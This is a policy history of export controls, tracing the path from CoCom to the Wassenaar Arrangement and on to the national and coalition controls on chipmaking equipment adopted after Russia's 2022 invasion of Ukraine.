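The allies were more willing to restrain arms sales to the four states Davis had named, but they did not put the names in writing. An American official told the House committee that the allies had agreed verbally on the countries of concern. Each government would decide for itself what restraint towards Iran or Libya required, particularly for dual-use goods.

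### Russia's admission and the arms sales to Iran

The talks soon expanded beyond CoCom's old membership. The European neutrals and New Zealand had joined by February 1994, and Russia wanted to be a founding member. Its admission became the most contentious issue because Russia was selling arms to Iran. It had signed a large multi-year contract with Iran in 1991, when its arms industry was losing foreign customers and domestic orders.

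The American government had a reason to settle this before letting Russia in. John Barker, a State Department official, testified that other arms exporters were giving up lucrative sales to Iran, and that if one major supplier resumed selling, it would be hard to persuade the rest to hold back (Washington File, *State Nonproliferation Official on Russian Arms Talks*, 2000). The same problem of assurance had kept Britain in CoCom in the 1970s.

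Russia and the United States reached terms in three steps. At a summit in September 1994, Yeltsin promised that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran, though it could complete existing ones. On 10 May 1995, the two presidents issued a joint statement extending the promise to "associated items" and confirming American support for Russia as a founding member of the new regime. In June, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a memorandum with the details. An annex listed the remaining deliveries, which Russia was to finish by the end of 1999. In return, the United States would take "appropriate steps" to spare Russia any penalties under American law for completing them.

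These deliveries included tanks and a third Kilo-class submarine, which reached Iran in 1996. The American military judged that the deliveries would not give Iran new capabilities or upset the regional balance. The memorandum was a political promise, not a treaty, and Barker admitted that the United States had little direct leverage. Washington was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in sales to join a group that would restrict its sales further. Russia may have valued membership mainly as proof that the West no longer treated it as an enemy, which Yeltsin had asked for in Vancouver.

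The promise seems to have had some effect. Barker testified in October 2000 that Russia had signed no new arms contracts with Iran, and he cited complaints in the Russian press about lost business. But he was defending the agreement during a presidential election in which Gore was a candidate. Russia had also wanted to continue some deliveries past the deadline, and in January 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright warned its foreign minister that doing so could lead to sanctions.

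### The founding document

The negotiations moved quickly once the Iran terms were settled. On 11–12 September 1995, the 28 members of the New Forum, as participants called the group, agreed on principles for export controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997). On 18 December the same governments agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's first plenary meeting opened in Vienna on 2 April 1996, with Argentina, South Korea and Romania as additional members, and ended without agreement. The arrangement's official history mentions only unresolved issues. A diplomat told Reuters that Russia had gone back on the 1995 agreement by refusing to notify the others of its arms sales to countries the West regarded as pariahs. Another said that the arrangement would cut into the only markets where the Russians could sell their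 weapons. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, summarised the report the next day and noted that Russia was trying hard to increase its arms exports. Both diplomats were anonymous, but their account fits Russia's commercial interests and its later resistance to stronger rules.

The meeting resumed on 11 July, with Bulgaria and Ukraine bringing the membership to 33. The next day the members adopted the founding document, the Initial Elements. They agreed to maintain controls on a common list of items and to report certain sales and refusals involving non-members. The reporting requirement formally covered the customers Russia had not wanted to discuss. The members left every licensing decision to the exporting government. In the public statement from their December meeting, they repeated that they would carry out all the measures "on the basis of national discretion".

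### Why replace CoCom, and with something twice its size?

CoCom's members kept their export controls in place and built a successor with nearly twice as many members, even though they had lost their common enemy and a larger group would find it harder to reach consensus. They could instead have gone back to controlling exports separately, and John Holum of the State Department told the Senate in 2000 that some would have been content with that. *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (Cupitt and Grillot 1997) examined this continued cooperation soon after Wassenaar began. Political scientists have several theories of why international institutions last, and three of them are relevant here.

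One theory is that a dominant power creates institutions that suit it and presses weaker states to join. The United States did propose the core list, the Cooperation Forum and the successor to CoCom, and it sponsored Russia's membership. Without American pressure, CoCom might well have had no successor. But if the theory were right, the United States should also have got the rules it wanted, and it failed to get the veto or advance notice. It had more influence over whether the organisation would exist than over what its members would have to do. Most of these accounts of the American role come from American officials, who had reason to stress their country's leadership.

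A second theory, that institutions are bargains among states that each expect to gain, better explains the size of the new organisation. CoCom could be small because its members made most of the technology they wanted to withhold, and all its targets were outside the group. An agreement to restrain arms sales to Iran, however, would have achieved little without Russia, one of the most likely sellers. Of the 16 founding members that had not belonged to CoCom, eight came from the former Soviet bloc and five were European neutrals. Sweden, Switzerland and South Korea had all been important suppliers outside CoCom. The theory also explains the weak rules, because governments that disagreed about Iran could all accept an obligation to report and consult.

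It is less clear why this bargain put advanced dual-use technology in the same organisation as arms. The United States needed Russia's cooperation to limit arms sales to Iran, but it did not obviously need to give Russia a say over which machine tools or electronics American allies controlled. The governments could have set up one body for arms-exporting states and a smaller one for states that made advanced technology.

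The theory of institutional inheritance helps explain why Wassenaar kept parts of CoCom. It holds that governments find it easier to adapt existing lists, procedures and working relationships than to start again. Davis told the Senate in 1994 that Washington wanted to preserve the allies' habits of cooperation from CoCom, such as drawing up lists and agreeing on licensing standards. All 17 members of CoCom joined Wassenaar. The negotiators began with CoCom's control list, and a Commerce Department official told the House committee that the new list differed little from the 1993 version, with the same nine categories and the same format. Reinsch complained in 2000 that the members had inherited a list that was designed to hold back Soviet weapons and industry and no longer suited their aims.

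CoCom's list and veto were both long established, so the members' interests explain better than inheritance why only the list survived. Governments gave up little by keeping the list, because each would decide for itself what to license. A veto would have let other governments block sales that a member wanted to make.

### Did the members bargain the veto away?

The order of events makes it unlikely that Washington traded the veto for Russia's membership. The allies had rejected the American proposals by 1994, and the veto lapsed when CoCom ended that March. Yeltsin made his first promise about Iran six months later. Once Russia was going to join, however, the United States had its own reason not to want a veto. Reinsch told the Senate that he was not sure Americans would want Russia to judge their exports to security partners in Asia and the Middle East.

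The evidence for the American proposals is thin. Holum and Reinsch first told Senator Joseph Lieberman that, as they understood it, the United States had not actively proposed a veto because the allies would never accept one. Reinsch corrected this a few minutes later, on someone's advice, but neither man gave details of the proposals. In both versions, the allies were unwilling to accept a veto.

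Frank Gaffney, an advocate of strict controls who testified at the same hearing, blamed the Clinton administration. He argued that it had filled senior posts with opponents of CoCom, so the allies could not take it seriously if it asked them to keep the veto. He may have been right that the administration lacked conviction, and it was loosening its own controls on computers at the time. But Gaffney conceded that the allies wanted CoCom ended. A more determined administration might have delayed the end, but it could not have forced the allies to keep submitting their sales for approval. Britain's break with the China embargo in 1957 had shown that the unanimity rule could not stop a major ally that was determined to sell.

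America's allies had accepted its vetoes in CoCom because they shared some fear of the Soviet Union. They did not regard Iran in the same way, so they no longer saw a purpose in the veto, though the United States did. Wassenaar's founders left the veto out because they disagreed about which countries to restrain and how far, and that disagreement would have weakened the new organisation even with a veto. Anyone who compares only the voting rules of CoCom and Wassenaar will therefore overstate the effect of dropping the veto, because the allies had also lost their common enemy.

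The rule may still have mattered for China, which was under CoCom's embargo until CoCom ended. The members had not eased the embargo's terms since Tiananmen. From April 1994 each government could decide alone whether to sell China a listed item, including chipmaking equipment. China was not among the four countries of concern in the new arrangement.

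## 1996–2021: How Wassenaar works and why it restrains members less

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) agreed in the Initial Elements to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in the trade in arms and dual-use items, and not to impede genuine civilian sales. Each government agreed to use its own policies to ensure that its exports did not build up military capabilities that threatened regional or international security.

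No member has to accept another's view of which exports contribute to a destabilising build-up of conventional weapons. In 1998 the members approved non-binding guidance on recognising such a build-up (republished in Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018).

### The lists and the notices

The members maintain a munitions list and a dual-use list, and have agreed to control everything on both. The dual-use list has three tiers. In December 2000, by GAO's count, 76 per cent of its items were basic, 19 per cent sensitive and 4 per cent very sensitive. Members promised "extreme vigilance" over the very sensitive items, but left each government to decide what that meant. The United States excluded these items from several of its licence exceptions, which otherwise let exporters ship controlled goods without applying for a licence, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*,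 a guide to the American rules.

The members review the lists regularly and meet each December in Vienna to adopt changes by consensus, which is also required to admit new members. A change has no legal force until governments write it into their own rules, which they do at different speeds. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found that the European Union adopted the changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all.

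Under national discretion, a member owes the others only information, mainly about exports to countries outside the arrangement:

- For items on the basic list, a member reports its refusals twice a year as totals, giving the destination country but not the buyer. It does not report approvals.
- For items on the sensitive and very sensitive lists, it sends a denial notification for each refusal, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. This names the buyer and gives the stated use and the reason for refusing. The member reports its approvals twice a year as totals, without naming the buyers.

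Members have to report a refusal only if their reasons for it were relevant to the arrangement's purposes, and they keep all this information confidential.

A separate rule covers undercutting, when a member approves a licence that another has refused in the past three years for "an essentially identical transaction". The approving member must inform all the others, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. It may still allow the sale, because the members explicitly agreed that one government's refusal does not oblige the rest to refuse. The rule was the same in the December 2011 version of the text, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012).

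### One machine tool under both regimes

Suppose a Chinese shipyard wants a five-axis milling machine. Country A suspects the yard will use it to make submarine propellers and refuses a licence. The yard then orders the same machine from a firm in country B.

Under CoCom, the machine would have been embargoed, so B's government would have had to request an exception, which A could have vetoed. B might have persuaded A to agree, as Heath persuaded Nixon over the Serpukhov computers, but the two governments would have argued about the sale before the machine was shipped.

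Under Wassenaar, what members must report depends on which tier the machine is in. Suppose it is on the sensitive list and A refuses the licence on 1 March. A has until 30 April to notify the other members. B's officials can then see the shipyard's name and A's reasons, and can ask A for more detail. If they still think the yard is harmless and approve the sale on 1 June, they have until 31 July to report it. By then the yard may already be using the machine. A can protest, but B has followed the rules.

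If the machine is on the basic list, B may never learn of A's refusal. A reports only a half-yearly total, which shows that it turned down a machine tool for someone in China. B's officials cannot tell from this that the shipyard's order is the same transaction, so they may undercut A without knowing it and therefore not report it.

In the regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, a government must consult another member before approving a sale that member has refused, though it can still approve the sale. Wassenaar has no such rule. It also lacks a stronger rule under which members would agree not to approve what another had refused. A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that this stronger rule was the only realistic way to relieve the competitive pressure to approve some exports.

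| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | None named; at first an informal understanding about Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Members | 7 at first, 17 by 1989 | 33 in 1996, now 42, including Russia |
| Changes to the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Licences | Any member could block the sale of an embargoed item | Each member decides alone |
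| Notice to the others | Before the sale, for embargoed items that needed an exception | After the decision, within 60 days or in half-yearly totals |
| Enforcement | National law | National law |
| Source of pressure | Fear of the Soviet Union; American vetoes, re-export licences and, early on, aid | Diplomatic protest; American re-export rules |

Members often sent even these notices late. GAO found that they submitted only about 36 per cent of their denial notifications on time between 1997 and 2001. Wassenaar's secretariat objected that it was still entering old notifications into its database and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed. Most members had gained access to an electronic reporting system in January 2002, which should have sped up reporting. The United States contributed to the delays by not reporting a refusal until the exporter had completed or given up an appeal.

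In each of the four regimes, between 45 and 65 per cent of the members had never reported refusing a licence, and three countries accounted for two-thirds of all denial notifications. Some of the governments that sent none may have had nothing to report, but others probably handled cases informally. Officials in Australia, France and Japan, for example, discouraged firms from applying for licences they were unlikely to get. If a firm never applies, its government has no refusal to report, and a second supplier gets no warning about the buyer.

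### Chipmaking equipment for China

The most detailed early evidence of Wassenaar's effects comes from GAO's April 2002 study of chipmaking in China. In 1986 Chinese factories were 7 to 10 years behind American ones. By 2001 the most advanced were at most two years behind, or about one generation of chips. All eight of the newest major factories had foreign partners or owners, and European, Japanese and American companies had supplied advanced equipment.

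The US Defense Department thought that GAO had exaggerated China's progress, and cited a RAND Corporation study that relied on data from 1997. GAO had more recent evidence, collected from the factories in 2001. But it measured what the equipment could produce, and three of the eight factories were wholly foreign-owned, so China's own engineers were probably further behind than the figures suggest.

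GAO concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment, mainly because the United States was the only member concerned about these purchases. European, Japanese and American officials all licensed machines at least two generations more advanced than Wassenaar's control threshold. Members also could not have followed the build-up through their reports, because they shared no information on approved exports for 97 per cent of the listed electronics items. The only chipmaking equipment on the sensitive list was a type of reactor that deposits thin layers of material on wafers to make specialised chips for uses including satellites and missiles.

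GAO's clearest case of undercutting involved one of these reactors. In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell one to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute, because it feared the machine would end up in military use. The institute bought a similar reactor from the German company Aixtron. The United States protested to Germany several times about such sales. GAO also found German reactors at institutes in Beijing and Nanjing that the United States considered too risky to supply. If the reactors were already on the sensitive list in 1998, the United States should have sent Germany a notice naming the Hebei institute, and German officials may well have approved the sale knowing of the refusal.

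Few such cases came to light. GAO asked companies in the industry's trade association for examples of sales they had lost to foreign competitors because of licence refusals. They offered six, and GAO could verify two. One was Emcore's. In the other, the California company ETEC lost an order from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2001 because its licence was taking too long. SMIC instead bought the machine, which makes the patterned masks used in lithography, from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model, so the US and Swedish governments did not disagree much about the buyer.

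American officials had been slow in the 1990s too, when China started a national chip programme called Project 909. William Reinsch, the former Commerce Department official, later testified that Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers had sold equipment to the project before American regulators finished discussing applications from American companies. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* cites his account as a warning that coordination is hard.

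The United States was also approving most of the sales its companies proposed. In fiscal years 1997 to 2000, it reviewed applications to export nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and refused about half of one per cent by value. Senior officials told GAO that they aimed to keep China at least two generations behind the state of the art. Three departments then denied that this was policy, although one of them, Commerce, said in the same comments that it limited certain exports this way. Many licences restricted what the Chinese buyer could make with the equipment, but American officials in China had not checked any of it in five years.

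Wassenaar's rules therefore explain only part of what happened. They let Germany supply a few institutes that the United States wanted to cut off, but they do not explain the growth of China's chip industry, because Washington had no settled policy of preventing it.

### The gap in machine-tool licensing

The allies appear to have differed more sharply over machine tools. According to *Wassenaar Failure*, a column in American Machinist, the United States refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese buyers in the mid to late 1990s, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The column is undated and gives no source for the figures, and its author, a lobbyist for American manufacturers, wanted looser controls. The direction of the difference is plausible, however. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a study for the Pentagon by Van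 Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), also found that American companies faced stricter controls on advanced machine tools than their foreign competitors.

Official figures from the following years show few refusals. A Commerce Department study, *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), counted 217 applications to export five-axis mills, grinders and similar machines between 2001 and 2007. The department approved 184, returned 30 without a decision and refused three. These figures do not disprove the lobbyist's claim, because they cover a later period, a narrower class of machines and every destination. American policy may have softened, or companies may have stopped applying for sales they expected to lose.

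American exporters were at a disadvantage even though few licences were refused. Watts and colleagues found that the United States took longer than other Wassenaar members to process licences, especially for China. This probably did little damage to the industry as a whole. Van Atta and colleagues found no compelling case that stricter American controls had reduced its market share. They traced its decline to decisions in the 1980s to concentrate on American carmakers and leave other customers to foreign firms. But they found that at some companies with advanced technology, the controls were holding back sales to China and pushing product development abroad.

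The controls also did little to keep the technology from China. Chinese buyers could order from Europe, and by 2009 manufacturers in China and Taiwan were making some five-axis machines about as accurate as American ones.

### A machine with only one supplier

Even though each member decides for itself what to license, a restriction can still be tight when one country makes the whole supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. They are on Wassenaar's list, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export them, but the listing does not oblige the Dutch government to refuse one. In 2019, after American lobbying, the government chose not to renew a licence for a sale to a Chinese customer.

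This decision kept EUV machines out of China because no other member could supply them. The Netherlands did not need anyone else to agree, and the United States had to persuade only one government. With the deposition reactors, American officials had to deal with a German supplier as well as an American one.

The restriction raised China's costs without stopping its progress. Chinese companies have made small numbers of near-frontier chips by exposing the same layer several times with an older type of lithography machine, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). AEI, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on these machines, estimates that SMIC's most advanced process of this kind costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and that as few as a fifth of the chips work.

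### Why members restrain one another less

The most obvious difference from CoCom is that Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's exports. The lack of a veto clearly mattered in the Hebei case, where the United States objected to a particular buyer but had no formal way to stop the sale. But the allies had also lost their common enemy, so comparing the two regimes cannot show which loss did more harm.

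The other three export control regimes are a better comparison because, like Wassenaar, they have no veto over licences, name no target and decide by consensus. In 2002, 28 countries belonged to all four. Yet only the nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological regimes had a rule that members consult before approving an export another member had refused. The most likely reason is that governments agree more readily about the danger of nuclear weapons or nerve gas than about that of computers and machine tools. They also lose less trade by controlling weapons technology. According to CSIS, Reinsch has testified that governments struggle to agree on what is important to control beyond a few items, such as fissile material and stealth technology.

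Wassenaar's members have acted together when they saw the same danger. They agreed on guidelines for exports of shoulder-fired missiles, and State Department officials described this agreement to GAO as a notable success. Russia took part in it but did not share the Western view of Iran. Its representative told GAO that his government considered Iran a "normal country" for export control purposes.

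Disagreement about China divided the old CoCom allies themselves. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the military competition with China, while Europe and East Asia have more to lose in trade. *Export controls spin out of control*, a later column by the same lobbyist in American Machinist, said that where Americans perceived a threat, their allies saw "a huge and attractive market".

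The size and variety of Wassenaar's membership only partly explain why it restrains members less. In 2002 the nuclear regime had the consultation rule even though it had 40 members, including Russia, while Wassenaar had 33 members and no such rule. Chipmaking equipment came mainly from the United States, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden, all of which except Sweden had belonged to CoCom. If these six countries had agreed about China, they could have restricted most of the trade by coordinating their own licences, without the agreement of Russia or Argentina.

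A varied membership made the rules harder to improve. Russia blocked agreement on several matters in the regimes it belonged to, including proposals to put more information in denial notifications. One government told GAO that the regime for chemical and biological technology reached consensus more easily because Russia was not in it. Some members also lacked the means to carry out their commitments. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no working controls on dual-use exports until June 2000.

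The United States had also lost some of the influence over other suppliers that its re-export licences gave it in the 1970s. By 2002 industry officials had told GAO they believed a Chinese factory could buy everything it needed to make chips from non-American sources. And Washington could not easily treat Aixtron as it had treated Toshiba, because nobody has suggested that Aixtron broke German law.

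The United States still had influence, as the Dutch decision on EUV machines showed, but did not always use it. The machine-tool lobbyist complained that the State Department was reluctant even to raise European licensing policies with the governments concerned.

Disagreement over China therefore best explains the sales of chipmaking equipment and machine tools. It also made the other weaknesses worse, because governments that agreed about a buyer would have had less need for a veto or for American pressure.

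### A veto without agreement on China

If Wassenaar had kept CoCom's veto, the United States could have used it against Aixtron's sale in 1998, and Germany might have given way. Aixtron was selling one reactor to a research institute suspected of military work, and a German minister would have found it awkward to defy a close ally over such a small order. A veto would probably have had the most effect in cases like this, where the trade was small and the objection specific.

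It would have been much harder to use against large commercial chip factories. Each factory needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, and the United States was licensing similar sales by its own companies. European governments would have suspected Washington of protecting American exporters, as they had in CoCom. They could have read the list more narrowly, demanded approvals in exchange for other concessions, or stopped complying, as Britain did with the stricter China embargo in 1957.

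The allies would also have had a reason to shorten the list. Under national discretion, a government can agree to list an item and still allow its export whenever it likes, so it gives up little by agreeing. If the United States could have vetoed exports of any listed item, governments would have resisted adding items that their companies hoped to sell to China, and the result might have been stricter control of fewer goods.

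The United States would have had to submit its own sales to the same procedure, and to Russian objections, and it valued its freedom to set its own licensing rules. In January 2002 it announced that exporters could ship computers to China, India and Russia without an individual licence up to a performance level almost seven times Wassenaar's threshold. Several members accused it of acting unilaterally, and in September all members agreed to raise the common threshold to the US level, GAO reported.

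A veto would therefore have stopped or delayed some sales, but it could not have recreated the Cold War embargo without agreement on China. The veto might have broken down early if the United States had used it against a major supplier's main exports.

### In Wassenaar's defence

Wassenaar's founders did not intend to embargo China, and the arrangement's stated purposes are still transparency and responsibility. By this standard, Germany's sale to the Hebei institute did not breach the rules, which allowed members to disagree about such sales.

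This defence is weakest on information, where the critics concentrate. The members wanted to prevent destabilising accumulations, but they did not report enough to detect one. Even for sensitive items, the half-yearly totals showed what a country had bought but not who had bought it or why. A member trying to judge China's progress in chipmaking would have learned more from visiting the factories, as GAO did, than from these totals.

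The control list has been more useful. Governments agree on it through technical discussions and then write it into national law, so exporters in dozens of countries need licences for much the same goods. The EU bases its common controls on the lists of all four regimes, and many countries outside the regimes use them as a reference, according to SIPRI. A government can restrict a sale at short notice much more easily if the exporter already needs a licence. When American officials lobbied the Dutch government over EUV machines, the Dutch could decline to renew an export licence.

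Membership has also led some countries to adopt controls they might otherwise have lacked. Argentina passed its law after American officials pointed out that it had not adopted Wassenaar's list. India and Mexico, which had once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them, joined Wassenaar and took on its commitments. A former head of the secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results" but that the situation would be worse without the arrangement.

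The evidence supports this modest claim better for the list than for the exchange of notices. The list remains useful only while members keep it up to date, and a single member can block any change.

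## 2022–2026: Russia's obstruction and the controls adopted outside Wassenaar

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stopped selling advanced technology to a country that still had a full say over their control list. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion. In late 2024, CSIS did not expect Russia to leave voluntarily, because membership gave it international status and the power to block proposals that might harm it.

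Russia has blocked some updates to the control list since the invasion, but the members also agreed on changes at each annual meeting from 2022 to 2025. Many later accounts give the impression that the list froze. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, for example, says that Russia has used its veto to block updates since the invasion.

### What the members agreed each year

The chair of each Wassenaar Arrangement plenary publishes a short summary. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported new controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of motor for propelling submarines. The members adopted these nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, at their first plenary since 2019, as the pandemic had prevented earlier meetings. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reported new controls on equipment for making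 certain electronic components, and the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reported new controls on technology for producing the metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) described revisions and removals but no new controls.

Over the same years, groups of members adopted other controls without a Wassenaar decision:

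| Year | Agreed in Wassenaar | Adopted outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine motors; revised entry on high-performance computers | Coalition controls on Russia; US controls on chipmaking equipment for China |
| 2023 | New controls on equipment for making certain electronic components | Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | New controls on metal powder technology and sub-orbital spacecraft | National controls in several countries, many on quantum computers and advanced chips |
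| 2025 | Revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying and ceramic composites; some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems removed | EU and UK controls on emerging technologies, including chipmaking equipment |
| 2026 | No result known by 5 December | Further EU and UK controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing |

Most of the controls that matter for advanced chips are in the last column. Russia's part in keeping them off Wassenaar's list is harder to establish, because the members keep their proposals and objections confidential. The clearest official statement is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), where the Commission explained that the export control regimes had made few list changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour since the invasion had made agreement difficult.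 The Commission discussed the regimes together and did not name the items that Russia had opposed.

The controls adopted outside Wassenaar are the best available guide to what Russia blocked, though an imperfect one. Some of these items may never have come up for a decision in Vienna. Others might have failed even without Russia's opposition, since the remaining members include India, Turkey and Mexico, and even the old CoCom allies have long disagreed about selling chipmaking equipment to China. Wassenaar is also slow, and CSIS estimates that adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years.

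Russia has not explained publicly why it allowed some changes. It may have done so because they affected it little. Under national discretion, a new entry does not oblige Russia to refuse exports to anyone, and most Western suppliers had already stopped selling it such goods. Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, would mainly hurt China, which has supplied much of Russia's electronics since 2022.

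It is also unclear whether obstruction grew worse in 2025. The chair's summaries are selective, so the members may have agreed on more than that year's summary mentions. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the EU's September 2026 update to its control list implemented 2025 decisions by Wassenaar and two other regimes. One addition, a ceramic composite for high-temperature uses, probably came from Wassenaar's revision of its entry on those materials. The chipmaking equipment in the same update reached the EU list by another route.

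South Korea took the chair for 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year, and the members were due to meet in Vienna that December. In each of the previous four years, the chair had issued a summary on the last day of the meeting, between 30 November and 5 December. No summary for 2026 seems to have appeared by 5 December.

### The coalition against Russia

Russia's veto mattered least for controls on Russia itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328*, which restricted exports to Russia of dual-use items and of other goods that could help modernise the Russian armed forces. The Commission undertook to work with partner countries to adjust the restrictions on these other goods where necessary. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia introduced similar controls, and more than thirty governments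 eventually took part.

These measures are sanctions on a named country. The EU's governments adopt such sanctions by unanimous foreign policy decision, so the measures did not need the agreement of Wassenaar's members. In May 2022 the EU also removed Russia from its general export authorisations.

To encourage other countries to join its controls, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made goods bound for Russia, but exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls. An allied government could therefore avoid American control over its firms' sales by regulating those sales itself. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, allies had ordered their firms to defy a similar American rule. This time they shared the American aim, and the exemption let them avoid another dispute over jurisdiction.

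Unlike Wassenaar, the coalition had a named target and broadly agreed on the danger, but it did not include every country through which goods could reach Russia. In April 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU restricted more entities outside Russia that had helped it get round controls on machine tools, microelectronics and drone components.

### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment

The United States had no such agreement on China when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, and it knew that its allies might not follow. American toolmakers had to stop some of their sales at once, while their competitors in Japan and the Netherlands could keep selling machines that American re-export rules did not cover.

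In late January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that Japan and the Netherlands would introduce their own controls. They never published the text. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July, nine and a half months after the American rule. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rule, and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. These machines, which print circuit patterns through a thin layer of water, are the older type that Chinese firms have used to make near-frontier chips. Neither country's rules named China, and each government kept the power to decide on every licence.

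Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of equipment in the meantime. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. It was 29 per cent for the whole year, up from 14 per cent in 2022.

The delay did not cause all of this increase. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier that it had been unable to deliver sooner, and that customers elsewhere were postponing theirs. The sales also included many older machines that the new rules did not cover. Buying continued after September. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to deliver some restricted models until the end of 2023, and China's share of sales was close to half in the first half of 2024, probably in part because buyers expected further restrictions.

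The delay gave Chinese firms time to buy machines that would later require a licence. But ASML's published percentages do not show how many of those purchases the new rules would have stopped. The number matters because a lithography machine can work for many years, and a factory keeps the machines it bought before the controls.

The three governments spent this time on persuasion and on changing national rules. Russia did not cause the delay, because the governments did not need its consent. A proposal in Wassenaar would probably have taken longer even without Russian opposition, because its members add new technologies slowly.

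### National lists and the American licence exception

In 2024 governments began applying the same approach to a wider range of technology. CSIS's chronology starts with France, which imposed national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors on 2 February. Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Finland tightened their rules or lists before Norway did so on 3 October. Japan said its controls were meant to supplement Wassenaar. Norway stressed that controls would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones.

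The changes came over eight months and did not match exactly. Hogan Lovells named seven EU countries with national lists and warned that the lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

The EU's single market made these differences harder to manage. Most dual-use goods move between EU countries without a licence. If France controlled a quantum component and another member state did not, a buyer could move the component to that state and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's vice-president responsible for trade, made this argument for a single EU list.

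EU law offered a partial remedy. A member state that adopts a national list must notify the Commission, which publishes it. Other member states can then require a licence for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains, but they do not have to.

The United States gave other governments a reason to copy its controls. On 6 September 2024, BIS announced controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistor technology and 3D printing, together with a licence exception for countries with equivalent rules. For example, an American firm can ship controlled quantum equipment to a laboratory in Japan without applying for a licence only if Japan has an equivalent control on that equipment.

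BIS assesses eligibility item by item. By CSIS's count, the exception covered 24 technologies and eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, but not every country qualified for every technology. Congress had offered non-members of CoCom a similar bargain in 1985.

The exception also protects the United States against resale, because sending the equipment on from Japan to China requires a Japanese licence. Washington does not have to police the resale itself, but it has to trust Japan's decision, and the exception does not commit Japan to refusing a licence.

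CSIS reported that experts considered this system the future of export controls and more flexible than a traditional regime. They also warned that it depends on officials knowing which companies make the critical technology and where. CSIS added that the United States may go back to extraterritorial measures if partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

### Commitments without a regime decision

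National lists did not give the EU the single list that Dombrovskis wanted. The Commission can amend the common list by a delegated act, but only "in conformity with" the obligations and commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes. For years this had meant copying the regimes' decisions. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission looked for a way to include items that most members of a regime supported but some had blocked. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*, the Commission suggested that its existing power might be enough.

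The argument depended on the meaning of "commitments". If all the EU's governments promised, as Wassenaar members, to control an item, that promise would count as a commitment even though Wassenaar had not adopted the control. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all made such promises for some additional items. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September and stated that some of the commitments were not yet reflected in Wassenaar's own list. The rules took effect in mid-November.

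This is a generous reading of the law. The power refers to commitments that states accept "as members" of a regime, and Cyprus, an EU member, does not belong to Wassenaar. A firm objecting to a control might also argue that a promise made among some members is not a commitment under the arrangement. But the Council and the European Parliament could each have stopped the act during a two-month scrutiny period, and neither did. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) described using such commitments as part of the Commission's normal practice and called for its power to continue for another five years.

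The route also appears to need the agreement of all 27 EU member states, so any one government could hold up an addition, as in Wassenaar. The EU group is smaller, however, and does not include Russia.

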